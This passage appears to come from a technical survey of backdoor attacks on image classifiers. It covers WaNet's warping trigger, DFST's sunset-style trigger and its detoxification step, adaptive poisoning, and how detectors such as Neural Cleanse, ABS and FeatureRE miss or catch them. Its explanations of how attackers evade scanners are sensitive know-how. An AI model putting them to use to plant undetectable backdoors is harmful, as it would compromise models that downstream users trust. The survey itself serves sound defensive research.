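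The four pruning methods leave an average ASR of 33.9%, and the five fine-tuning methods leave 29.8%. Seven of the nine succeed by Xu and colleagues' 60% threshold, but fine-pruning leaves 71.7% and I-BAU 76.0%, so a backdoor that is easy to detect can still be hard to remove. Results also vary by dataset. CLP left 49.0% here, 0.5% on traffic signs and 64.9% on the ImageNet subset.

An experiment in *Neural Cleanse* suggests why pruning can work poorly. In the second-to-last layer, the 1% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. But weaker neurons could still carry the signal after those were removed, so Wang and colleagues had to prune nearly 30% of that layer to disable the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, which lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, bringing the ASR below 1%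 in all four BadNets models with at most 8% of the neurons removed, so the results depend heavily on which layer is pruned.

Retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor in those four models. After one pass through a tenth of the training data (or all of it, for the smallest dataset), the ASR was still 93% or more. Clean images contain no trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it. Wang and colleagues could remove most of the backdoor's effect because detection had given them a close copy of the trigger. When they pasted this recovered patch onto a fifth of the same images and kept the correct labels, a single pass brought the ASR down to between 0.1% and 6.7%.

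## WaNet: a trigger people cannot see

A BadNets patch covers part of the picture with something that doesn't belong there, so a person can notice it and a search can recover it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) proposed a trigger that bends the whole picture very slightly without adding any content. They argued that people easily spot an out-of-place object but are bad at recognising small geometric distortions, which neural networks detect well. They assume a supply-chain attacker.

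### A fixed warp that changes every picture differently

The attacker draws one displacement field $M$ at random and uses it for every picture. The field starts as a coarse grid of control points spread evenly over the image, 4 by 4 in the main experiments. Each point gets a random horizontal and vertical displacement, and the attacker rescales them all to a chosen average size. Smooth interpolation then extends the displacements to every pixel. At position $u$, the warped picture is

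$$T(x)(u) = x\big(u + M(u)\big),$$

so each pixel takes its colour from a point slightly to one side. That point usually falls between pixels, in which case the program averages the nearest ones, weighting closer pixels more heavily.

Suppose the field at one pixel points a quarter of a pixel to the right. In an evenly dark area of brightness 40, the pixel stays at 40. If its right-hand neighbour has a brightness of 200, the pixel becomes $0.75\times40+0.25\times200=80$. For small displacements, the change is roughly

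$$T(x)(u)-x(u) \approx \nabla x(u)\cdot M(u),$$

where $\nabla x(u)$ is the slope of the brightness at that point. The warp is therefore an input-dependent trigger even though $M$ never changes.

Ordinary poisoning with warped pictures produces a working backdoor, but Nguyen and Tran found that the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They added a "noise mode" to training, which shows the network other warps with the correct labels:

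$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(T_M(x),\,t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (T_{M+\text{noise}}(x),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\\ (x,\,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_M$ is the warp with field $M$. To keep its loss low, the network must respond to $M$ and ignore similar fields. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a BA of 94.2% and an ASR of 99.6%, and it classified 93.6% of pictures with a noisy warp correctly. The backdoor also worked when Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, with a BA of 98% and an ASR of 96%.

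WaNet's backdoor is harder to plant than one triggered by a patch. Nguyen and Tran trained eight networks with different warping fields, and all had an ASR close to 99.4%. But when Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet at a poisoning rate of 5%, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% depending on the random seed, while that of BadNets, a patch attack, varied by less than half a percentage point. On the transformer ViT-Small, WaNet reached an ASR of only 22%.

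### Can people see it?

Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how the attack worked, then asked them to judge whether each of 50 traffic-sign pictures was genuine. Half of the pictures were triggered copies of the other 25. The participants were wrong 28.0% of the time for WaNet and 7.4% of the time for a patch. They mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones and caught the rest. They most often spotted the trigger when a circle wasn't quite round or an edge curved slightly. People who knew nothing about warping would probably have caught fewer of the warped signs, but the test included none. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) ran a test of the same design in *BppAttack* and measured an error rate of 30.9% for WaNet. The word "imperceptible" in the WaNet paper's title is too strong for an observer who knows what to look for.

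### Why no small patch imitates a warp

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch that works on every picture. A patch changes the brightness of each pixel by $m(u)\,(p(u)-x(u))$, which depends only on that pixel's own value, while the warp's change also depends on the neighbouring pixels. In the example above, the warp leaves one pixel of brightness 40 unchanged and raises another to 80, but any given patch would change both by the same amount. No mask and pattern can therefore reproduce the warp across many pictures.

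The warping trigger alone doesn't defeat Neural Cleanse, because the search only has to find some pattern that activates the backdoor. In networks trained without noise mode, a few scattered dots activated it, and the outlier test flagged those networks. With noise mode, the dots no longer worked. The smallest pattern for the target class "airplane" was about as large as in a clean network, where it looks vaguely like an airplane. The anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets, and on two of them it was lower than the clean network's.

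Later tests were less favourable to the attack. In *BAN*, a paper on a detector that disturbs a network's weights, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on 20 WaNet models for each of three architectures. It flagged 11, 10 and 13 of the 20, and none of the 60 clean models. Noise mode evidently doesn't always remove the shortcuts that a patch can exploit.

STRIP has trouble detecting warped pictures because blending them with other pictures destroys the warp. The network's predictions then become as uncertain as they would for clean pictures.

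Two related attacks also avoid a fixed pattern. BppAttack reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 32, so a brightness of 100 becomes 99, and then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide visible bands. In the human test, people were wrong 49.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking colour depth might reveal the trigger. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each picture, and trains the classifier to ignore a pattern made for another picture. On CIFAR-10, a picture's own pattern had an ASR of 99.3%, while the classifier still recognised 88.2% of pictures that carried another picture's pattern. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 ResNet18 models that Xu and colleagues trained with either attack.

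### A quiet trigger with a strong internal response

WaNet looks quite different inside the network. The table compares it with BadNets and BppAttack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The first five rows come from Tajalli and colleagues, and the last two from Xu and Koffas.

| Measure | BadNets | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the picture ($\ell_2$ distance) | 2.84 | 1.42 | 0.53 |
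| TAC | 3.90 | 10.7 | 8.50 |
| Channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) | 6.59 | 6.33 | 9.42 |
| TAC relative to a clean network, times UCLC | 16.2 | 9.30 | 21.0 |
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Average ASR after pruning (%) | 33.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Average ASR after fine-tuning (%) | 29.8 | 1.6 | 8.1 |

The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so it gives large changes extra weight. By this measure, WaNet changes the picture half as much as BadNets. By the sum of absolute changes, it changes the picture 3.5 times as much, because it alters nearly every edge a little. Despite its smaller $\ell_2$ distance, WaNet has the highest TAC of the nine attacks that poison training data, and its TAC is higher than that of BadNets on all four datasets. The 17% variation between training runs is far too small to explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

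The WaNet backdoor was also much easier to remove. All nine pruning and fine-tuning methods in Xu and Koffas's CIFAR-10 tests reduced its ASR to 5% or less. In *BAN*, plain fine-tuning on clean images reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.1% but left that of BadNets at 87.8%.

Nguyen and Tran had reported the opposite for fine-pruning. As they removed dormant neurons, accuracy on clean pictures never rose much above the ASR, so they concluded that pruning could not remove the backdoor. Xu and Koffas's version fine-tunes the network after pruning it, and reduced the ASR to 4.6%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 1.0%, so fine-tuning was probably responsible for most of the reduction.

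Nguyen and Tran also found that spectral signatures couldn't separate triggered training pictures from clean ones, and suggested that no small group of neurons dominates a WaNet backdoor. The later pruning results are hard to reconcile with that suggestion, because three methods that remove selected neurons or channels without fine-tuning afterwards reduced the ASR to between 0.5% and 3.2% and kept BA above 91%.

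### Does a faint trigger need strong features?

Xu and Koffas conjecture that a trigger which changes the pixels very little needs more influential internal features to succeed. The earlier toy network can illustrate their reasoning. Its trigger had to add more than 3 to the difference between the two scores to turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. If a patch changes the input by 3 units, the network must amplify that change by a factor of just over 1, but if a warp changes it by only half a unit, the factor must be more than 6. Channels that amplify so strongly should stand out to a defender, and removing them should remove the backdoor.

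The arithmetic shows that a faint trigger needs more amplification, but not that the resulting shift in activations, which TAC measures, must be larger than a patch's. A warp also shifts the activations of a clean network. Tajalli and colleagues' combined measure accounts for this, and WaNet scores lower on it than BadNets on all four datasets.

The Lipschitz bound is closer to the quantity the argument is about, since it limits how much a channel can amplify a change. BppAttack, the fainter of the two triggers, has a higher bound than BadNets on all four datasets, while WaNet has a higher bound on only two. But the bound covers any possible change to the input, so it may be a poor guide to the response to one particular trigger.

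In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the backdoor features directly. They fitted a mask that divides the last hidden layer's features into a part that classifies clean pictures correctly and a remainder that misclassifies them, with a penalty on the size of the first part. Using only the remainder gave a loss of 0.26 for BadNets, 2.34 for WaNet, 2.25 for the input-aware attack and 2.80 for BppAttack. They take a high loss as evidence of strong backdoor features. But a network that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and only BppAttack's loss is clearly higher than that. The first part took up about 90% of the mask for WaNet and 96% for the input-aware attack, so the remainder may have contained too little information to classify anything. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to a high loss that BadNets produced without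 the penalty.

An experiment by Xu and Koffas gives the conjecture some further support. They repeatedly suppressed the most sensitive channels while planting each backdoor, to make the network spread it more widely. This made BadNets much more resistant to a pruning defence, but helped WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack only a little. They suspect that these three attacks can't work without prominent features.

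However, faintness may not be what makes removal easy. Wang and colleagues criticise the input-aware attack for its large pixel changes, yet defences remove it about as easily as WaNet. Its average ASR is 0.8% after pruning and 4.5% after fine-tuning. All three attacks train the network to ignore changes similar to the trigger, and this training might itself produce a specialised detector that a defender can easily remove. Pruning WaNet models trained with and without noise mode would help separate the two explanations.

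The silhouette score also counts against the conjecture, because it places WaNet's triggered pictures closer to the clean ones than BadNets' triggered pictures are. Tajalli and colleagues attribute this to the triggered pictures splitting by their original class, with triggered ships in one group and triggered dogs in another. The split increases distances among the triggered pictures and so lowers the score, even if every subgroup lies well away from the clean pictures. To allow for this, they compare each subgroup with clean pictures of the target class. On this measure, where a higher value means more overlap, WaNet scores 0.641 and BadNets 0.574 on CIFAR-10. The correction therefore doesn't show stronger separation for WaNet, and the difference between the two scores is no larger than the variation between runs of t-SNE.

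A still fainter trigger shows that the features of triggered pictures need not form a separate cluster. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, change fewer than 1% of the pixels, each by a single brightness level out of 256. During training they penalise the squared distance between a triggered picture's features and the average features of the target class. On traffic signs the attack reached an ASR of 99.9%, with a BA of 97.6%, compared with 98.1% for a clean network. If the penalty works as intended, the features of triggered pictures mix with those of clean pictures of the target class. But the network must still turn a tiny change in a stop sign into the features of a speed-limit sign, so the attack fits the claim about amplification. It contradicts only the further claim that strong amplification must separate triggered pictures from clean ones in feature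 space.

How easily WaNet can be removed also depends on the setting. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, Xu and Koffas used a different architecture, InceptionNeXt. There, the pruning method CLP left WaNet with an ASR of 99.8%, compared with 2.1% on CIFAR-10. On the same ImageNet subset, CLP left BppAttack with an ASR of 2.3%, and the fine-tuning method FT-SAM reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.7% while lowering BA by less than one percentage point.

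## DFST: an image style as the trigger

WaNet bends every picture with the same displacement field, so a short formula still describes its trigger. Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST), which Cheng and colleagues presented along with their definition of a feature-space attack, instead uses a generative network to make any picture look like a photograph taken at sunset. The attacker must control training, so DFST is a supply-chain attack.

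### Making the network learn the whole style

The generator is half of a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate between two collections of pictures without matched examples. One network gives ordinary pictures a sunset style, and the other removes it. Training penalises differences between the original picture and the version that has passed through both networks, which helps a stop sign stay recognisable after the change of style.

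The attacker adds restyled pictures to the training set and labels them as the target class. Cheng and colleagues found that this alone hid the backdoor poorly. The sunset pictures share a purplish tint, and the network learned only the tint. A plain colour filter therefore also activated the backdoor, and a scanner can find a colour filter much more easily than a style.

WaNet's noise mode counters a similar shortcut by training the network on other warps with correct labels. In DFST, the attacker must first find the shortcuts, in a step Cheng and colleagues call detoxification. The attacker compares each neuron's activation on a clean picture and on the restyled version. A neuron counts as compromised if the increase is large relative to both its clean value and the highest activation in its layer. The attacker then trains a second generative network to alter clean pictures so that they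 activate the compromised neurons and produce the target class, while the other neurons' activations and the picture's appearance change little. Because this network is simpler than the style generator, it tends to find simple cues such as the tint.

The attacker adds these altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the classifier to ignore the cue. The cycle repeats until the second network finds no more cues. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the first two rounds revealed mainly colour filters, and the third revealed a subtler pattern.

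Cheng and colleagues tested DFST on nine classifiers for small photographs, traffic signs, faces and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ASR ranged from 85.2% to 99.9%. The two face classifiers had the lowest ASR, 85.2% and 92.0%, and lost about 2.5 percentage points of BA, while the other seven lost less than one point or gained slightly. These figures were measured before detoxification. The researchers report only small fluctuations in BA and ASR during detoxification for the six classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs.

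The DFST paper does not test whether people notice the trigger. Instead, it reports giving restyled pictures to clean classifiers, which still recognised between 55% and 88% of them. The restyling changes the pixels a lot. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an $\ell_2$ distance of 10.8, almost four times that of BadNets, and across all their datasets only one of the ten attacks changed the input more on average. DFST therefore relies on the restyled picture looking plausible. Someone who sees it next to the original will notice the difference, but someone who sees only the restyled picture may take it for an ordinary photograph in evening light.

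### Why three scanners missed it

Cheng and colleagues ran three scanners on the finished networks, and none detected the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small patch, gave anomaly indices between 1.3 and 1.9, below its threshold of 2. The style changes the whole picture, so a patch with the same effect must be large, and the target class does not stand out.

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts inside the network. It takes a clean picture, changes the activation of one neuron while leaving the others in that layer alone, and records how the class scores respond. If $h$ is the vector of activations in a layer and $g_t$ the score that the later layers compute for class $t$, the response to setting neuron $k$ to the value $v$ is

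$$S_{k,t}(v) = g_t(h_1,\dots,h_{k-1},\,v,\,h_{k+1},\dots,h_n).$$

A neuron is suspect if raising $v$ greatly increases the score of the same class whatever the picture shows. ABS then searches for a small patch or a simple filter that activates the suspect neuron, and flags the network only if that patch or filter causes misclassification. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one picture per class.

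In the toy network with the yellow square, the score for "speed limit" must rise by more than 3 to change the answer for a clean stop sign. The trigger raises the square detector's output to 5, and this output feeds the score with a weight of 1, so the detector can change the answer alone. ABS therefore finds the detector easily.

Suppose instead that 50 neurons detect the trigger together. Each rises from 0 to 1 when the trigger is present, and each feeds "speed limit" with a weight of 0.1. They still add 5 to the score, so the backdoor still works. But a single neuron would have to reach 30 to change the answer on its own, which is 30 times its value when the trigger is present. Searching for a pattern that excites one of these neurons doesn't help much either, because that pattern may not excite the other 49.

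Detoxification pushes the network in this direction. ABS flagged five of the nine networks before detoxification and none afterwards. The other four escaped ABS even before detoxification, so the style alone was sometimes enough. In a traffic-sign network that Cheng and colleagues examined, the number of compromised neurons fell with each round, especially in the early layers, and the number of individual neurons from which they could recover a working trigger fell even faster.

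The third scanner, ULP, uses a set of input patterns to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently. It learns these patterns from many examples of both kinds of network. Kolouri and colleagues (2020) reported in *Universal Litmus Patterns* an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to nearly 1 on four datasets, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Cheng and colleagues tried ULP on three DFST networks, and it missed all of them. This is weaker evidence than the ABS result, because Cheng and colleagues trained ULP on 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks from an existing collection with no DFST backdoors. It was impractical for them to build enough DFST networks to retrain it.

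### FeatureRE: searching for a trigger by its effect on the features

Neural Cleanse restricts its search by patch size, which doesn't work for a style. FeatureRE, by Wang and colleagues, moves the main restriction into feature space.

They reason that a backdoor trigger works on almost any picture, so the network must recognise it regardless of what else the picture shows. Some group of neurons should therefore take nearly the same values for every triggered picture. In the toy network, a triggered stop sign has the features $(4,1,5)$ and a triggered warning sign might have $(1,2,5)$. The first two features vary with the sign, and the third is always 5.

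If $a$ is a vector of activations, $m$ a mask that selects the neurons involved and $q$ the values they take, the triggered pictures lie close to the set

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot q\}.$$

Wang and colleagues call this a hyperplane. Strictly, it is one only if the mask selects a single neuron, because each additional neuron removes another dimension, but this doesn't affect the method.

To test the idea, they built six backdoored ResNet18 networks with different triggers, including a patch, a colour filter, WaNet's warp and the input-aware pattern. They used an attribution method to pick the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to each backdoor, then plotted how strongly those neurons responded. The response was nearly the same for most triggered pictures, but not for clean ones. The evidence is a set of plots, and choosing the neurons required access to the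 true trigger.

A defender doesn't have the trigger, so FeatureRE searches for the mask and a trigger at the same time. Let $A$ be the part of the network up to the last convolutional layer and $B$ the rest, so that $f(x)=B(A(x))$. Let $X$ be a small set of clean pictures and $F$ a trigger function, which FeatureRE represents as an image-to-image neural network so that it can express warps and styles as well as patches. For each candidate target class $t$, the problem is

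$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot q),\,t\big), \qquad a\in A(X),\quad q=\mathrm{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big),$$

subject to

$$\|F(X)-X\|\le\tau_1,\qquad \mathrm{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \|m\|\le\tau_3 .$$

The method applies $F$ to the clean pictures and averages the resulting activations on the masked neurons to get $q$. It then takes the activations of the clean pictures without $F$, replaces those of the masked neurons with $q$, and passes the result through the remaining layers. The loss is low if the network then outputs $t$.

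Computing $q$ from altered pictures matters because activations, unlike pixels, have no fixed range of valid values. An unconstrained search over activations could return values that no picture produces.

The limit $\tau_1$ on the change to the picture is there because attackers usually want triggered pictures to look much like the originals. Without it, $F$ could paint a speed-limit sign over every stop sign, which would work on a clean network too. The limit $\tau_2$ on the standard deviation applies the observation about hyperplanes. It rules out functions that push each picture into the target class in a different way, because those would give the masked neurons different values from picture to picture. The limit $\tau_3$ keeps the mask small. A mask over the whole layer could replace all of a picture's features with those of an ordinary speed-limit sign, and every class would then look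 like the target of a backdoor.

The defaults are 0.15 for $\tau_1$, 0.25 for $\tau_2$ and 5% of the feature space for $\tau_3$. In each step the method first improves $F$ and then $m$, adding a penalty to the loss whenever a limit is exceeded. It flags the network if overwriting the masked neurons makes it classify more than 80% of the clean pictures as the target class. The published algorithm repeats the search for every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes. It needs about ten clean pictures per class, and its accuracy drops markedly with fewer.

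### How FeatureRE compares with pixel searches

Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four other trigger-inversion methods on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 networks and measured the share that each method classified correctly. A method that labels every network clean would score 50%.

| Method | Patch (BadNets) | Colour filter | Warp (WaNet) | Input-aware pattern |
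|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| TABOR | 93% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| K-arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

All five methods detect the patch trigger well, but only FeatureRE stays accurate on the other triggers. TABOR, which is based on Neural Cleanse, flagged three of the 20 WaNet networks and three of the 20 clean ones, so its results did not distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. For each attack, FeatureRE found 18 to 20 of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one clean network.

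FeatureRE was somewhat less accurate in smaller tests on other attacks, at 85% on a clean-label attack and 90% when each class had its own target. Moving the split between $A$ and $B$ to an earlier layer also lowered average accuracy, from about 95% to 87% at the ninth convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to later layers separating the trigger from the picture's other features more cleanly.

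The FeatureRE paper uses DFST to motivate its method but does not test the method on DFST. The closest trigger in its comparison is a colour filter, which resembles the shortcut that DFST's detoxification removes. A fully detoxified style might involve more neurons than FeatureRE's 5% mask can cover, so its 93% result on filters may overstate how well it would detect DFST.

FeatureRE also uses the mask to repair the network. It reverses the sign of every activation the mask selects, which moves triggered pictures off the hyperplane without retraining. Across five backdoored networks, this lowered the average ASR from 96.8% to 0.26% and barely changed BA. For the colour filter, ASR fell from 99.0% to 0.3%, while BA stayed at 91.3%.

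An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train against it. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the training loss that makes the network's response to the trigger depend on the picture's other features. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% on ordinary BadNets networks to 65% on these. The added term also lowered BA from 94.3% to 87.4% and ASR from nearly 100% to 93.7%. The seven-point drop in BA would probably alert a customer who knows what accuracy to expect.

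Wang and colleagues argue that some such loss is unavoidable, because a network that mixes trigger features with ordinary ones must get worse at using one or the other. A single attempt can't establish that, and Xu, Koffas and colleagues later designed an attack, Grond, that evaded FeatureRE without a comparable loss.

### UNICORN: a patch in some other space

FeatureRE's trigger function can express almost any change to a picture. In the following year, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, gave the search more structure by treating different triggers as patches in different spaces. Let $\psi$ be a function that converts a picture into another representation and $\psi^{-1}$ one that converts it back. A general trigger is then

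$$T(x)=\psi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\psi(x)+m\odot p\big).$$

If $\psi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the BadNets formula. If $\psi$ splits the picture into waves of different frequencies, the formula also covers a trigger that adds a faint ripple to the whole picture. The ripple changes every pixel but only a few frequencies, so it is a small patch in frequency space. The hope is that a style such as DFST's "sunset" is also a compact change in some representation.

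The defender doesn't know which space the attacker used, so UNICORN searches for $\psi$, $m$ and $p$ together. Like FeatureRE, it requires the trigger to act through a separable group of activations. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, the recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.6% across eight attacks and nine network architectures.

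That figure shows that UNICORN finds working triggers in backdoored networks, but a scanner must also find none in clean ones. A search that can choose its own representation may find a trigger in any network. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that UNICORN had a high false-positive rate and tended to report every class as a target, even in networks trained only on clean data.

A recovered pattern may be a natural feature of the target class rather than an injected trigger. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that also presents ABS, proposes telling the two apart by comparing features symmetrically between classes.

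### DFST leaves a large footprint in feature space

In feature space, DFST's poisoned images separate from clean ones about as clearly as images with BadNets' white square do, even though detoxification is supposed to make DFST's style trigger subtle. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.519 for DFST, the highest of the nine attacks that poison training data, and 0.507 for BadNets.

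The 50-neuron example shows how this can happen even though ABS finds nothing. Each neuron moves by only 1, but together they move the features by a distance of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, which is more than the 5 for the single square detector. Spreading the response over many neurons makes each one look ordinary, but it doesn't bring triggered pictures closer to clean ones, which a feature-hiding attack has to do.

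The channel measurements are consistent with this. DFST's channel Lipschitz bound is 6.16, almost the same as the 6.09 of a clean network. On Tajalli and colleagues' combined measure of trigger response and influence, DFST scores 3.70 and BadNets 16.2. However, part of that gap arises simply because the measure divides by how much the trigger moves a clean network's activations, and a change of style moves them a great deal.

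A customer who receives only the finished network can't calculate the silhouette score, which requires the poisoned training pictures, but can still try to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested this on a DFST network with an ASR of 100%. Plain fine-tuning on clean pictures lowered the ASR to 2.1%. The average over five fine-tuning methods was 9.2%, compared with 29.8% for BadNets. Average BA fell from 95.2% to 92.6%.

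Pruning gave less consistent results. Three methods reduced the ASR to between 3.5% and 12.7%, but fine-pruning left it at 93.8%. This is odd because fine-pruning also ends with fine-tuning, which had almost eliminated the backdoor when used alone. The retraining settings probably matter a good deal.

Cheng and colleagues had found DFST robust to another kind of retraining. They trained six DFST networks further on clean pictures with small adversarial changes, a standard way to harden a classifier, and ASR stayed above 94%. They also reported that ordinary image processing did not weaken the attack, but the strongest noise they tried cut one network's ASR from 99% to 71%. That noise also cut the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to 65%, so it would make a poor defence.

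### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Before detoxification, both the sunset style and a plain purple filter activate DFST's backdoor. Abad and colleagues argued in March 2026 that backdoored networks normally respond to triggers other than the attacker's, so a defence can disable the attacker's trigger and leave others working.

Their argument concerns the direction in which the trigger moves the features. If $\delta_x=\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)$ is the shift for one picture, the backdoor direction is the average shift, rescaled to length 1:

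$$d=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_x]}{\|\mathbb{E}[\delta_x]\|_2}.$$

The target class's weights in the last layer split into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it, $w_t=v_t d+\hat w_t$. A change to the picture that shifts its features by $\delta'$ therefore adds

$$w_t^\top\delta' = v_t\,(d^\top\delta') + \hat w_t^\top\delta'$$

to the target's score. Abad and colleagues measured a large $v_t$ in a backdoored network, and they expect the second term to be small because unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Any change that moves the features far enough along $d$ should then activate the backdoor, whatever it looks like.

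Many such changes should exist because the network compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the last hidden layer of ResNet18 has 512. For small changes, where the network behaves almost linearly, at least 2,560 independent pixel changes leave the features unchanged. Adding some of these to a working trigger produces another working trigger.

The paper's theory is a geometric argument, though the abstract describes it as a proof. It depends on the assumptions that most triggered pictures shift in roughly the same direction and that the second term stays small. The argument makes alternative triggers plausible but doesn't show that they must survive a particular defence.

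In their first experiment, Abad and colleagues tested the direction $d$ by moving the features of 100 clean pictures along it inside a BadNets network. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger usually moves them, and to nearly 100% when they had moved the full distance.

They then searched for pictures that produce such a shift. Starting from a clean picture $x$, the search looks for a nearby picture $x'$ that solves

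$$\max_{x'}\; -\ell(f(x'),t)+\beta\,\langle\phi(x'),d\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term rewards the target class, the second rewards movement along the backdoor direction, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel can change. With $\varepsilon$ at about an eighth of the brightness range, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of images for all four attacks tested in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest success rate was 63%, for the input-aware attack.

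The main test applied two published repairs, BAN and NAD, before the search. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean network. The table gives the ASR of the original and alternative triggers on CIFAR-10. The Blend attack mixes a faint, fixed image into the whole picture.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
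|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Both repairs worked by the usual standard, since chance is 10% with ten classes. The alternative triggers still succeeded on most pictures, but below the 90% rate that the paper's introduction gives for such triggers after a defence.

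Abad and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 networks on correctly labeled pictures with the alternative triggers, but this did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of trigger still had an ASR above 95% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and triggers from a fresh search did about as well. Only the input-aware network had a low ASR after retraining, at 17.8%. A fresh search with a larger cap on the pixel changes raised it to 73.8%.

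These results could also come from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, carefully chosen changes that make even a clean network give a wrong answer. A search aimed at a particular class often succeeds with no backdoor present. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers don't work on clean networks, but they don't report how often their search succeeds on them, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% in the table comes from the backdoor.

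The second term in the search is meant to settle this by steering towards the backdoor direction, and the resulting pictures do align more closely with that direction. But a standard search without the term achieved similar success rates, between 94% and 100% on CIFAR-10 with the same cap. Movement along $d$ is also weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, because $d$ points towards the target class and any successful attack on that class is likely to move the features partly in that direction.

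The alternative triggers are also less convenient than the originals. The search needs access to the network's internals and produces a separate change for each picture, while a BadNets attacker can put the same sticker on any sign. A supply-chain attacker would have the original network but might not have the repaired one. Abad and colleagues leave open whether a trigger made for one network works on another, and whether a single alternative pattern could work on many pictures. If one could, that would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor itself had survived.

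DFST was not among the four attacks they tested. Xu, Koffas and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.1% after fine-tuning, but only with the attacker's own sunset style, so a different style or a plain tint might still activate the backdoor.

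## Adaptive poisoning: making triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the model

DFST spreads the model's response to the trigger over many neurons, but triggered images still form a separate group in feature space. A defender who has the training data can look for that group with activation clustering or spectral signatures. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a data-poisoning attacker can stop the group from forming.

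Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend adapt two ordinary attacks. Adap-Patch uses small patches, like BadNets. Adap-Blend starts from Blend, which mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image.

### Why the groups separate, and how to mix them

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for latent separability. A poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so the network will classify it as a speed limit sign only if the trigger produces a signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The network can also fit every poisoned example by linking the trigger to the speed limit label, without using the rest of the picture. In both cases, the poisoned pictures have a large feature that clean ones lack.

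The adaptive attacks therefore leave some triggered pictures correctly labelled. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from all classes, and a picture of class $y$ receives the label

$$\begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta\\ y & \text{with probability } \eta,\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the target class and $\eta$ is 1/2 for Adap-Blend and 2/3 for Adap-Patch. A network that let the trigger decide alone would get the correctly labelled pictures wrong. To fit them all, it must combine the trigger with details of each picture, so the features of a poisoned stop sign keep more of the stop sign and less of the trigger.

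This also weakens the backdoor, because the network learns that a triggered stop sign is often labeled "stop". The attacker compensates by using a weaker trigger in training than in the attack. In the toy network, a clean stop sign scores 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". If the weak trigger raises the third feature by 3, the scores tie at 4, and small differences between pictures can decide the label. If the full trigger raises the feature by 6, "speed limit" scores 7 and wins. A filter applied to the training data has only the smaller shift to detect.

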